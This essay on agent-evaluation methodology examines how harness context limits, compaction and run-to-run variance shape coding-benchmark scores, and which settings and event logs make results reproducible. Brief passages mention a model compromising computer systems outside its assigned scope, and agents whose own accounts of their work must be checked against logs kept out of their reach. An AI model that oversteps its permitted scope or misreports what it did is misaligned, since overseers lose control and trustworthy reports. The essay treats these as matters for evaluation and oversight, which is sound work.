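An evaluator can often tell the difference by reading the model's reasoning, which may show that it gave up or forgot something it had already found. Xia and colleagues left closed models out of their study because developers usually encrypt those models' reasoning. Official assessors sometimes get better access. OpenAI gave METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for its evaluation. It also provided a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness, which makes it easier to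 test the model with the context management it has in OpenAI's own products. Assessors who use UK AISI's Inspect can set the compaction method and threshold themselves.

A single score for GPT-5.6 Sol could also mislead. The model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, but OpenAI's own run, three weeks after the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out, showed that it could learn in unfamiliar situations. The system card treats the model as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, the level at which OpenAI adds safeguards. That is compatible with the 7.8%, because ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games don't test hacking or biology. The card also concludes that the model does not reach High capability in AI self-improvement. Negative findings like this one are the most likely to be affected by a harness limit, because research takes many steps.

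The objection to hand-built harnesses matters less here. Opus 4.6's 97.1% on a familiar game was poor evidence of general intelligence because people had supplied much of the solution. But if the task were an attack on a particular kind of power station, the attackers could supply the same kind of help, so the 97.1% would be the relevant score.

The most direct way to check how much a score depends on the context policy is to run the test again with a looser limit or a different policy. A second run doesn't necessarily cost more. ARC Prize paid 34% less to run Astra at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness.

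## Are these effects larger than the difference between two identical runs?

Rerunning a test with the same settings usually gives a different score, so a context policy's effect on a score means little unless it is larger than the difference between two identical runs. Many of the experiments in earlier sections ran each task only once per setting, so they couldn't measure that difference directly.

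### How much a score moves by itself

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times for each of the twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. Scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token. This is partly because rounding errors in the computation differ from run to run.

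Two runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their text. On one task from the web framework Django, a model's two runs began with the same 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the total score does, because gains and losses mostly cancel. In 2024, Yang and colleagues ran SWE-agent six times on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The scores stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

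If two runs of *n* tasks disagree on a share *f* of them purely by chance, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about

√(*f* / *n*)

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. With *f* = 13%, the margin is 10.5 points for 45 tasks and 3.4 points for 445.

The same reasoning gives a better test of the SWE-agent experiments on viewer windows and search tools. Judging from the six repeated runs, about 12% of tasks changed outcome between any two runs, so a single run should fall within about 3 points of the six-run average of 17.9%. The 30-line viewer scored 3.6 points below that average, the whole-file viewer 5.2 below and one-at-a-time search 5.9 below. Rerun variation alone would rarely produce drops that large. Removing the search tools lowered the score by only 2.2 points, which could be chance. These comparisons apply to one old model on one set of tasks.

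Small effects take many runs to detect. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs two runs of each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, about nine for a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference. Neither of their harnesses truncated or compacted anything, so they couldn't measure whether compaction makes scores more or less variable.

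### The case that harness differences are overrated

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used the difference between identical runs as their baseline. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators expected to take at least an hour. They repeated many of the runs without changing anything. The table shows how often two runs of the same task had different outcomes.

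| Difference between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) |
|---|---:|
| None (a rerun) | 13% |
| Harness | 13% |
| Model | 26% |

Switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the agent with the same setup. It also had little effect on which source files the agent edited. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical sets of files, identical reruns scored 0.80, runs in different harnesses 0.79, and runs with different models 0.74.

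The 45 hard tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference between two harnesses, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on most of the remaining tasks, 445 of which they could score. This gave twelve comparisons between two harnesses with the same model. In eight of them, the 90% interval for the difference was entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (−0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every request and mini-SWE-agent about 800.

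Some differences that might have looked like harness effects appeared in only one of two runs. With the model HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved 26 of the hard tasks and OpenCode solved 21 in the first run, but both solved 24 in the second. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

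Three other studies also found little difference in success. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, scores differed between harnesses by 0 to 8 points. (The paper's breakdown of outcomes lists slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.) Each combination of model and harness was run only once, so we can't tell whether even the largest gap exceeds the variation between identical runs.

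*Harness or Model?* compared the AI companies' own harnesses with deepagents on 80 private programming tasks, with two attempts at each. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, a difference of −1.25 points (95% interval −10.0 to +7.5). GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents, a difference of +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9). These intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses perform equally well.

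*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the Qwen Code harness with the same model and 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The solve rate did not improve significantly, while later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. With 50 tasks, a change of several percentage points from one release to the next could easily be chance, but a steady improvement across all 35 releases would have been easier to detect.

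Costs often differed more clearly than scores. Liu and Han found that on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. Vats and Golev report a much larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their totals come to under 800 tokens per turn for Goose and about 26,000 for OpenCode. A harness that resends its instructions and history every turn could hardly use as few as 800, so Goose probably counts tokens differently.

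### When the harness did matter

With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 70.1% of Liu and Han's larger set, compared with 78.2% for Claude Code and 79.3% for mini-SWE-agent. Much of this gap was associated with a 32,000-token limit on each model reply. In 34 runs, the model reached this limit in its final reply and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. All but one of those runs failed, and 32 left the program's files unchanged. Claude Code also cut off replies in 52 runs, but it normally asked the model to continue, and only one run ended at the limit.

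Liu and Han's output cap limits the text the model writes, whereas the output caps in earlier sections limit the text it reads. After a harness truncates an observation, the model can still act, and a marker may prompt it to look for the missing text. But a reply cut off in the middle of its reasoning contains no tool call, so the agent stops unless the harness asks it to continue.

The evidence suggests but does not establish that the reply limit caused the deficit. When Liu and Han excluded tasks on which either harness had reached a limit or lost its run to a fault, OpenCode's deficits fell from 7.9 and 9.2 points to 3.4 and 4.6. They also raised the limit to 131,000 tokens on 73 affected tasks, and successful runs rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, though that increase could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076).

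With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks over two runs (90% interval 7 to 23). This was the largest difference in 21 comparisons on those tasks, so chance has probably inflated it. On the larger set, the same two harnesses differed by less than 2 points.

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) reports much larger differences. It tested three smaller open models in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and each model's score varied by 28 to 44 points between harnesses. Two of the harnesses follow a more fixed procedure than an ordinary agent loop, and the experiment used reduced versions of both. The table shows the scores in the other four.

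| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61% | 63% | 57% | 22% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51% | 42% | 49% | 51% |
| Devstral-Small | 44% | 54% | 22% | 31% |

Zhao and colleagues ran each combination once. If 13% of outcomes changed by chance, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so rerun variation can't plausibly explain gaps of 20 to 40 points. But the gaps may partly reflect limits that differed between harnesses, some of which the team adjusted during the experiment to stop very long runs.

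Bjarnason and colleagues found a similarly large difference with ten runs in each harness. A larger model from the same family, Devstral-2, solved an average of 63.5% of tasks in their minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Some models seem to depend much more than others on the tools and formats they receive, and Liu and Han tested three popular, actively maintained harnesses. Their results therefore don't show that harnesses are interchangeable in general.

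### How a large effect becomes a small average

Liu and Han found small differences, which is compatible with context policies having large effects in small windows. Fan and colleagues' agents without context management overflowed a 32,000-token window in 78.7% of runs, and Lewis's shortening rule made little difference once the window was large. Liu and Han gave their two Qwen models a 131,000-token window, and their other models also had large windows, so context limits affected far fewer runs.

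Long observations were also rare. mini-SWE-agent shortens any observation above 10,000 characters, but 90% of the tool results from GLM-5.3-Flash had about 3,100 characters or fewer in all three harnesses. Claude Code compacted the history in eight of this model's 45 runs on the hard tasks, and OpenCode never did. For the Qwen models, Liu and Han set Claude Code to compact at around 78,000 tokens, about the same point as OpenCode. This made the comparison fairer but removed one difference between the two context policies.

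As with output caps, the average changes by the exposure, *e*, times the change in success on the affected tasks, *d*. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent, which has no compaction, overflowed the window and failed on 11 of the 45 hard tasks, so *e* is 24%. Claude Code or OpenCode solved three of those 11. If a context policy had rescued exactly those three, *d* would be 27 points and the average would rise by 6.7 points. On the larger set, 18 tasks overflowed, so *e* is 4%, and another harness solved six of them. On the same assumption, *d* would be 33 points and the average would rise by 1.3 points. The effect on the affected tasks is similar in both sets, but the average changes five times as much on the hard tasks because a larger share of them overflowed.

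The same calculation can be applied to OpenCode's reply limit, which ended 34 of 445 runs (7.6%). Of those 34 runs, 3% succeeded, compared with 69% of Claude Code's runs with a cut reply. If OpenCode could have matched that rate by asking the model to continue, its score would have risen by about 5 points, a little over half of its deficit. This is a rough estimate because the tasks weren't the same.

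Suppose a tighter output cap removes output in 10% of tasks and lowers success on those tasks by 30 points. The average success rate then falls by 3 points. According to Liu and Han, a comparison of single runs on 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. By a rough calculation, it would detect a 3-point loss only about a third of the time.

The next table shows an invented example of such a result, in which the cap truncates at least one observation in 45 tasks and 14% of the other 400 change outcome by chance.

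| Tasks | Number | Solved only with the loose cap | Solved only with the tight cap | Change in score | *p* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cap cut something | 45 | 16 | 2 | −31 points | 0.001 |
| Cap cut nothing | 400 | 28 | 28 | 0 points | 1.0 |
| All | 445 | 44 | 30 | −3.1 points | 0.13 |

The first row shows a severe loss that is very unlikely to be chance, but an evaluator who looked only at the bottom row would report no significant effect. The average also depends on which tasks are chosen. If the cap cut something in half of them and did the same harm each time, the average loss would be about 15 points, so a harmless result on short tasks is weak evidence that the cap is harmless on long ones.

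### Why whole-harness comparisons can't isolate a cap

Besides their context policies, two harnesses have different instructions, tools, and rules for failed actions, and often different time and turn limits. Vats and Golev limited two of their harnesses to 40 turns but couldn't set a limit for OpenCode, which exceeded 40 turns in 12% to 29% of its runs. In *Harness or Model?*, Opus 4.8 reached the 20-minute time limit in 32 of 160 runs with deepagents but in only one run with Anthropic's harness.

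The connection between a harness and the benchmark can change the score more than any of these effects. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.

An average difference near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. In *Harness or Model?*, Opus 4.8 scored 9.0 points lower in Anthropic's harness than in deepagents on 61 repository tasks, but 23.7 points higher on 19 programming-contest problems. Weighted by the number of tasks, these give the overall difference of −1.25 points. This split is post hoc, so it needs a separate test. A context policy could similarly help on long tasks and do harm on others.

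Successive versions of one harness are easier to compare than different products. Ben Sghaier and colleagues matched code changes in Qwen Code to the parts of the harness they affected. Changes to context management and to the layer that communicates with the model were most often associated with worse results. This is a reason to test changes to context management carefully, but it doesn't show that they caused the declines, because each release combined many changes.

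### A test that could isolate one

A test of an output cap would need to:

1. keep the model, the harness version and every other setting fixed, and vary only the cap;
2. run each task several times under both settings, with the two settings alternating so that changes in the provider's service affect both equally;
3. record the original length of every tool result and whether the cap shortened it;
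4. report the difference separately for tasks with and without exposure, as well as the average.

Tasks without exposure can be used to check the comparison. The cap removed nothing from them, so a clear difference between the two settings on these tasks would suggest that something else in the experiment changed.

The evaluator should use separate runs with the loose cap to decide which tasks count as exposed. A run that is already failing often lasts longer and has more chances to produce a long output. If the same runs determined both exposure and success, the exposed group would contain too many failures that the cap didn't cause.

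One preliminary run per task isn't enough either. In another check, Liu and Han selected 41 tasks because OpenCode had failed on them after the model's reply was cut off or without changing any files. The reply had been cut off in 33 of the original runs. They then repeated the tasks with a harness that would prompt the model to continue if either problem occurred, and the prompt was needed in only 15% of runs. Whether a task triggers an output cap could vary in the same way, so it is better to record how often this happens across several runs than to label the task after one.

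Evaluators could remove more of the random variation by starting both settings from the same point. They would save the conversation and the agent's files just before the cap first shortens something, then continue several times with the shortened text and several times with the full text. Both groups would share every earlier decision, so the early divergence that Bjarnason and colleagues observed would no longer add to the difference. This also saves money because only runs that reach the cap need extra continuations, but the test environment must be able to restore its exact state.

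## Which settings must be recorded for a result to be reproducible?

The tests in the previous section work only if the evaluator recorded what each limit did. How much to record depends on what someone else will want to repeat, and people mean three different things by reproducing an agent result:

- a rerun, which repeats the test with the same model, harness, settings and tasks to see whether the score is about the same;
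- a replay, which recovers the exact text the model read before each action in one run;
- a check of the conclusion, which asks whether the claim based on the score still holds, perhaps in a different harness.

A rerun needs the settings, the software versions and the starting files, but no transcripts. Its score will rarely match the original exactly. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified, so the difference between two runs of the same setup has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). A repeat of a test of that size should therefore score within about 4 points of the original. A larger gap is a reason to look for a setting that changed.

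A replay needs the model's inputs, because a second run with the same settings will soon diverge from the first. Lewis's harness shortens text by fixed rules, so anyone with the full tool results, the rules and the same code could rebuild those inputs. Summaries must be saved word for word, since a summariser may write something different the next time. A replay can show whether the decisive line was in the model's input when it made its mistake. An evaluator can also send one saved input to the model many times to see how often it chooses the same action.

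Checking a conclusion may require changing the harness on purpose. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept two ways of comparing models. A locked-harness protocol tests every model in one specified harness, and its ranking holds only for that harness. A factorial protocol tests every model in several harnesses and splits the variation in scores into three parts:

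total variance = model + harness + interaction

The interaction is large when a harness suits some models better than others. The formula has no term for random variation between identical runs, so if each pair of model and harness runs only once, that variation counts as interaction and makes harnesses look more model-specific than they are. The number of runs per pair should therefore also be recorded.

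### The settings

The table gives a sample record for the invented run in which an agent repairs a program that has the wrong database port. "Prudence" marks settings that can change the model's input but have no clearly measured effect on success.

| Setting | Sample entry | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap: size, unit, part kept | 6,000 characters of command output, half from each end | Prudence: the one direct test was inconclusive |
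| Truncation marker | "234,000 characters omitted. Full output in test.log" | Prudence: agents narrowed their requests more often after markers with advice, but perhaps for other reasons |
| Viewer window | 100 lines | GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of tasks with 100 lines and 12.7% with whole files |
| Search cap and result order | 50 matches, folders in alphabetical order | Prudence: the order decides which matches the cap keeps |
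| History method, trigger, turns kept | Summarise the oldest 6 turns when 11 have accumulated, keep the latest 5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.2% on BrowseComp with summaries and 67.6% with Discard-all |
| Summariser model, prompt, temperature | The agent's own model, summary.txt, 0 | Prudence: differences between rewriting models could be chance |
| Context budget | 32,000 tokens | Without a policy, four models averaged 10.0% at 32,000 tokens and 48.1% at 128,000 |
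| Overflow behaviour | Stop, then test the files as they are | 78.7% of those models' unmanaged runs overflowed at 32,000 tokens |
| Reply limit and what follows | 4,000 tokens, then ask the model to continue | OpenCode's limit ended 34 of 445 runs, and 33 of them failed |
| Turn, time and cost limits | 100 turns, 30 minutes, no cost limit | Opus 4.8 ran out of time in 32 of 160 runs in one harness and in one run in another |
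| Provider features and earlier reasoning | Server-side shortening off, reasoning kept | GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI changed two such settings |
| Harness version and configuration hash | 1.4.2, 9f3c71… | Claude Code and Inspect both changed what an existing setting does |
| Model version, provider, run date | Dated model name, provider's own API, 7 October 2026 | Prudence: a provider can change the model behind a name |
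| Attempts per task and how the result is chosen | One attempt, final files | The SWE-agent runs of 2024 solved about 18% each, but 32.7% of tasks in at least one of six |

Evaluators have more reason to suspect that the output cap affects results than they do for any other setting, but they have the least evidence about it. The effect of the exact values in a history policy is also uncertain. Lewis halved and doubled every cap on older tool results in tests on 15 tasks. The agent solved five tasks with the halved caps and four with the doubled ones, compared with six and seven in two identical runs at the original values. The test was too small to show that the values don't matter, and recording them takes one line each.

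The overflow entry must also state what the evaluator does with unfinished work. In *Harness or Model?*, the harness cancelled 81 runs at the time limit, and 22 of them had already produced a patch that passed the tests. A timeout counted as a failure in the study's early design documents, but the grader tested whatever patch existed. An evaluator who followed the written plan would have reported a different score from the same runs.

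### Versions and hashes

A harness often combines settings from several places, such as built-in defaults, a project file and the command line. The resolved configuration is the final set of values. A hash of this configuration is a short code computed from its contents, and in practice any change to the contents produces a different hash. Two runs with the same hash therefore used the same recorded values.

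A hash of the configuration file doesn't reveal the values in it, so the evaluator has to keep the file as well. The hash also doesn't reflect changes in the code. If the file contains "auto" and a new release changes what "auto" means, the harness behaves differently but the hash stays the same, so the record needs the software version too. The hash can also change when nothing important has, for example because the file contains a path that differs between two computers.

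Lewis has published one of the more complete records of this kind. It includes the configuration files for the four main small-window comparisons and a provenance file with a hash of each resolved configuration. The provenance file identifies the code completely for three of those comparisons. For SWE-bench Pro, 632 of 871 results have their own code stamp, and the other 239, which came from later continuations of work on a task, do not. The missing stamps do not show that different code ran, as Lewis notes, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

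The model's version can be harder to establish than the harness's. Before each batch of runs, the software in *Harness or Model?* checked which model the provider was serving. When it requested "gpt-5.5", for example, OpenAI served "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". The software also queried each model for its training cutoff date, but DeepSeek's model returned three different dates, so the study treated these answers as advisory. One check went to a service's default route while the experiment used another company's servers, so it might have approved a model that the experiment wasn't using.

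Defaults on the provider's side can change too. Vats and Golev used both of their models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, and left temperature and the other sampling settings at their defaults. They warn that these defaults, the route and the model version can all change between runs. To repeat the experiment exactly, someone would have to fix all three at their original values.

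### The events

Settings describe what a harness would do to a long output, but only a log of events shows what it did. For each run, an evaluator should save:

1. every tool result in full, with its original length;
2. the length the model received in each request, and the rule that shortened it;
3. every summary as written, with the turns it replaced;
4. every input as the harness sent it, including the harness's own reminders;
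5. the provider's report of anything it removed, the token counts for each request, and the reason the run ended.

Here are some entries from the log of the invented run.

| Turn | Event | Original length | Length the model received | Rule |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Agent prints the test log | 240,000 characters | 6,000 characters | Output cap |
| 2 | Agent searches the log for "error" | 180 matches | 50 matches | Search cap |
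| 3 | Agent searches the log for "port" | 4 matches | 4 matches | None |
| 5 | Agent opens a source file | 1,200 lines | 100 lines | Viewer window |
| 11 | Harness summarises turns 1 to 6 | 12,000 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Summary trigger |

These entries and the saved text together explain much of the run. The model didn't receive the decisive line until turn 3, because the line was in the middle of the log and was the 73rd match for "error". The saved summary and the later inputs show whether the model still had the port numbers from turn 12 onwards.

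A log must record more than one "length shown" for each tool result, because the harness can shorten a result after the model first sees it. In one run by Lewis, a 26,684-character result arrived whole at turn 5 and was eventually cut to 512 characters, with shortening starting at turn 60. A log of only the first length would wrongly suggest that the model could still read the whole result. In the same run, the harness detected at turn 32 that the model was repeating itself and told it to change its approach. A replay must include that reminder too, because it became part of the model's input.

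Raw events also let an evaluator correct mistakes later. *Harness or Model?* double-counted cached tokens, which overstated the cost of most deepagents runs by a factor of roughly five to eight. The raw token counts for each turn were still available, so the revised paper could recalculate the costs. It couldn't fix its output-cap test in the same way, because the logs held only previews of the tool results.

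Some token counts were also missing. For Opus 4.8, deepagents cost an estimated 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own harness, but 58 runs on the Anthropic account had ended without a usage record. Depending on which harness those runs belonged to, the true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, so either harness could have been cheaper.

The evaluator should store the log where the agent can't reach it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, keeps the record of tool calls and observations outside the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. The simulated services the agent uses, such as email, also log the requests they receive. With these records, Ye and colleagues can compare the agent's account of its work with what happened. The service logs can't show how much of a reply the model read, so the evaluator still needs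 a record of the model's inputs.

### Exposure for each limit

The log also records each limit's exposure. Lewis reports exposure for each small-window comparison, along with when shortening began and how much text it removed. FeatureBench, in the last row, is a benchmark in which agents add features to existing software.

| Benchmark | Window (tokens) | Runs with shortening | Median first turn | Median share of text removed |
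|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 43,008 | 63.3% | 23 | 52.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20,480 | 82.8% | 10 | 45.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 49,152 | 77.8% | 13 | 64.4% |
| FeatureBench | 47,104 | 78.1% | 9 | 55.7% |

The last two columns cover only runs with shortening. Unlike exposure alone, they help distinguish a policy that trims a few old results near the end from one that removes half of the text early on.

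Each limit needs its own count of the runs it affected. In the FeatureBench runs, the harness shortened new shell output in 16 of 183 runs (8.7%) and shortened older results in 143 (78.1%). An evaluator who reported only that the harness removed text in at least 78% of runs might attribute a loss to the limit on new output when the rule for older results caused it.

### What evaluators publish now

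Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two reported scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. The scores came from different harnesses, and they couldn't tell after an afternoon of reading whether the two were comparable. This led them to audit twelve papers that had introduced well-known benchmarks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* gives each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it describes each of five things: the benchmark, harness, model settings, costs and failures.

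The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four on ordinary question-and-answer or coding tests. None of the eight reported the cost of its runs or identified its test environment by a digest, a hash of the environment's contents. Some gave a tag, such as "latest", but a tag can later point to different contents.

One person scored every paper in a single pass, and some scores were judgement calls. The original SWE-bench paper, for instance, got zero for its harness even though it tested models without an agent. The audit covers papers that introduced benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well developers document their latest models.

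The audit's own standard is too lenient about context limits. Its harness section covers the name and version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment, but not output caps or the history policy. A reader who knows the version of an open harness can look up its default limits, but can't tell which ones the evaluator changed.

Zhang and colleagues want disclosure to cover how the harness builds the model's context, handles tool calls and checks results because, they claim, the choice of harness often affects scores on long tasks at least as much as the choice between models of similar ability. On one leaderboard, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness called SEAL, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL. However, models from the top of a leaderboard are bound to have similar scores, so a wider selection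 could reverse that comparison. Liu and Han found that changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness.

The case for disclosure holds whichever effect is usually larger, because a reader who doesn't know the harness can't tell whether a particular score is an exception. The exceptions can be extreme in safety tests. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on how readily a model compromises computer systems outside its assigned scope. The measured tendency could fall by more than a factor of 100 when OpenAI switched from its research set-up to a production harness and system prompt. Because the harness and system prompt changed together, the drop can't be attributed to the harness alone. The paper also proposes recording any changes to the harness during a run, since a file saved at the start wouldn't include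 them.

Common evaluation software makes some of this easier, since an evaluator can copy settings such as Inspect's compaction threshold into the record. But it can record only what each harness provides. Vats and Golev used Harbor, a framework that runs different harnesses on the same tasks, and could get only a total token count from Goose, without separate figures for input and output. They published their configurations and raw logs, so others can examine details missing from the summary figures.

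A published score also needs a label that readers will see, which ARC Prize's single column of ARC-AGI-3 scores still lacks.

### One attempt to use a published model

A question on Hugging Face shows what can go wrong even when a developer discloses several settings. The description of Kwaipilot's open coding model KAT-Dev-72B-Exp reports a score of 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified "when evaluated strictly with the SWE-agent scaffold". It lists a temperature of 0.6, a maximum of 150 turns and a *history_processors.n* of 100, and refers readers to a file for the other settings.

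In *Context Length Exceeded Issue*, the user skywalker317 described trying to reproduce the result in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a shell. The runs often exceeded a 128,000-token window. According to the post, the official set-up had worked with only 85,000 tokens and had tools for editing files and submitting the answer. The user asked whether those tools or some way of managing the context explained the difference. The thread shows no reply.

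The user had changed the harness, so this was closer to a check of whether the model performs as well elsewhere than to a rerun. The published settings still help narrow down the explanation. If *n* is the number of recent observations that SWE-agent keeps whole, masking began only after about 100 turns. An agent that starts with 3,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per turn fills an 85,000-token window after 41 turns. To reach turn 100 without overflowing, it could add only about 820 tokens per turn. Masking therefore probably did little to keep the official runs within the window, unless their turns were very short.

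The official runs may well have had short turns, since SWE-agent's tools usually return little text. The model may also have needed more turns with an unfamiliar set of tools. Or some official runs may have overflowed, and the harness submitted whatever patch existed instead of reporting an error. Readers could have distinguished between these explanations if the length of each observation, the number of overflows and the rule for unfinished patches had been recorded.

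*KAT Coder V2.5 Dev* reports a gap of about 10 points between Kwaipilot's results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the official ones on three versions of SWE-bench. Kwaipilot attributes the gap mainly to the harness version and to changes the Qwen team made to the test sets. That is plausible, but a reader can't confirm it without comparing both configurations and both sets of tasks.

### Storage, secrecy and closed products

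The files needed to store every input are small, even though the harness sends the history again on each turn. The largest group of runs in Lewis's main experiments, 316 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, used 657 million input tokens, or about 2.6 GB of uncompressed English text at four characters per token. An evaluator can reduce this further by saving each message once and listing which messages, in which shortened form, went into each request. For the invented 40-turn run with no history policy, saving every input separately takes about 6.7 MB, while saving each message once takes 0.3 MB.

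A single tool result can be far larger, since Claude Code allows a command to write up to 5 GB. For results that large, an evaluator could keep the length, a hash, and the parts the model received. This record would still show that a limit applied, but nobody could recover the removed output from it.

A stronger objection is that full logs may contain private code, test answers that would spoil a benchmark, or instructions for an attack. *Harness or Model?* keeps its tasks private for this reason and publishes its code and summary data. Lewis doesn't publish the raw runs either. But evaluators can usually publish the settings, the lengths, the rule behind each cut and the exposure figures, which reveal very little about a task, and let a trusted outsider inspect the text. If a system prompt is confidential, a hash can at least show whether two tests used the same one.

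With closed products, some of the record may not be available in readable form outside the company, as with OpenAI's encrypted compaction item. Ye and colleagues avoid product harnesses, arguing that a score from one reflects the harness's engineering as well as the model, and that nobody can reproduce the score after the product changes. They run all 14 models in their own harness, with no model-specific instructions or retry rules.

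Their second reason applies only if the old version is unavailable. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, so old releases of an open harness can remain usable. But a provider can change or withdraw features on its own servers at any time. To support a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, an evaluator should still test the product as well, record everything it exposes, and mark the remaining fields "unknown". The result describes the product on the date of the test, and nobody should expect to repeat it exactly.

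### When does a changed limit call for new runs?

Harness developers often change limits, and rerunning a large evaluation after each change would be wasteful. With a good log, an evaluator can check whether a rerun is necessary by counting the recorded observations that the new limit would have treated differently.

For an output cap, suppose the unit, the part kept and the marker stay the same. An observation of original length *ℓ* reaches the model in a different form if

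*ℓ* > min(*c*_old, *c*_new)

where *c*_old and *c*_new are the two caps. Raising the cap therefore affects every observation that the old cap cut, including those that the new cap would still cut. If a run contains no such observation, and nothing else has changed, every input in it would have been the same under the new cap. The run remains valid.

The affected runs limit how far the score could move. It would be lowest if they had all failed and highest if they had all succeeded. The next table shows an invented evaluation of 500 tasks, with one run per task and a cap of 30,000 characters. The agent solved 300 tasks (60.0%).

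| New cap | Observations treated differently | Runs affected | Affected runs that succeeded | Possible score for these runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 59.2% to 60.4% |
| 10,000 | 212 | 61 | 38 | 52.4% to 64.6% |

Raising the cap to 50,000 could change the score by less than a point, so it should not affect any conclusion that allows for ordinary variation between runs. Lowering it to 10,000 could reduce the score by as much as 7.6 points, to 52.4%, so new runs are needed unless the conclusion would still hold at that score. The true effect of either change is probably much smaller. A future run could still be affected even where the count is zero. If none of 500 independent runs is affected, the true rate of affected runs could be as high as about 0.6% (a 95% upper limit).

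If the evaluator saved the state of each affected run just before its first changed observation, they only have to repeat the rest of that run. Restarting only the affected runs from the beginning would bias the result, because a new attempt might never produce a long output. Without saved states, it is safer to repeat the whole evaluation.

The same count works for other limits, but the condition differs. A new search cap affects searches with more matches than the smaller of the old and new caps, while a new result order can affect any search with at least two matches. A new viewer window affects calls that used the default page length when more lines remained than the smaller window shows. A new marker affects every observation that contained the old one. If a tool's description includes the limit, changing the number changes the first input of every run, even if no output comes near the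 limit. The evaluator then has to either judge whether the new wording could affect the results or repeat the runs.

Changes to a history policy usually affect many more runs. Lowering a token trigger affects every run whose history reached the new threshold, and raising it affects every run in which the old trigger fired. In each affected run, only the turns before the model's input first changes remain valid, because the model might have acted differently from then on. If masking keeps the last five observations instead of the last ten, the input changes in every run that reaches its seventh turn, so nearly all runs would have to be repeated.
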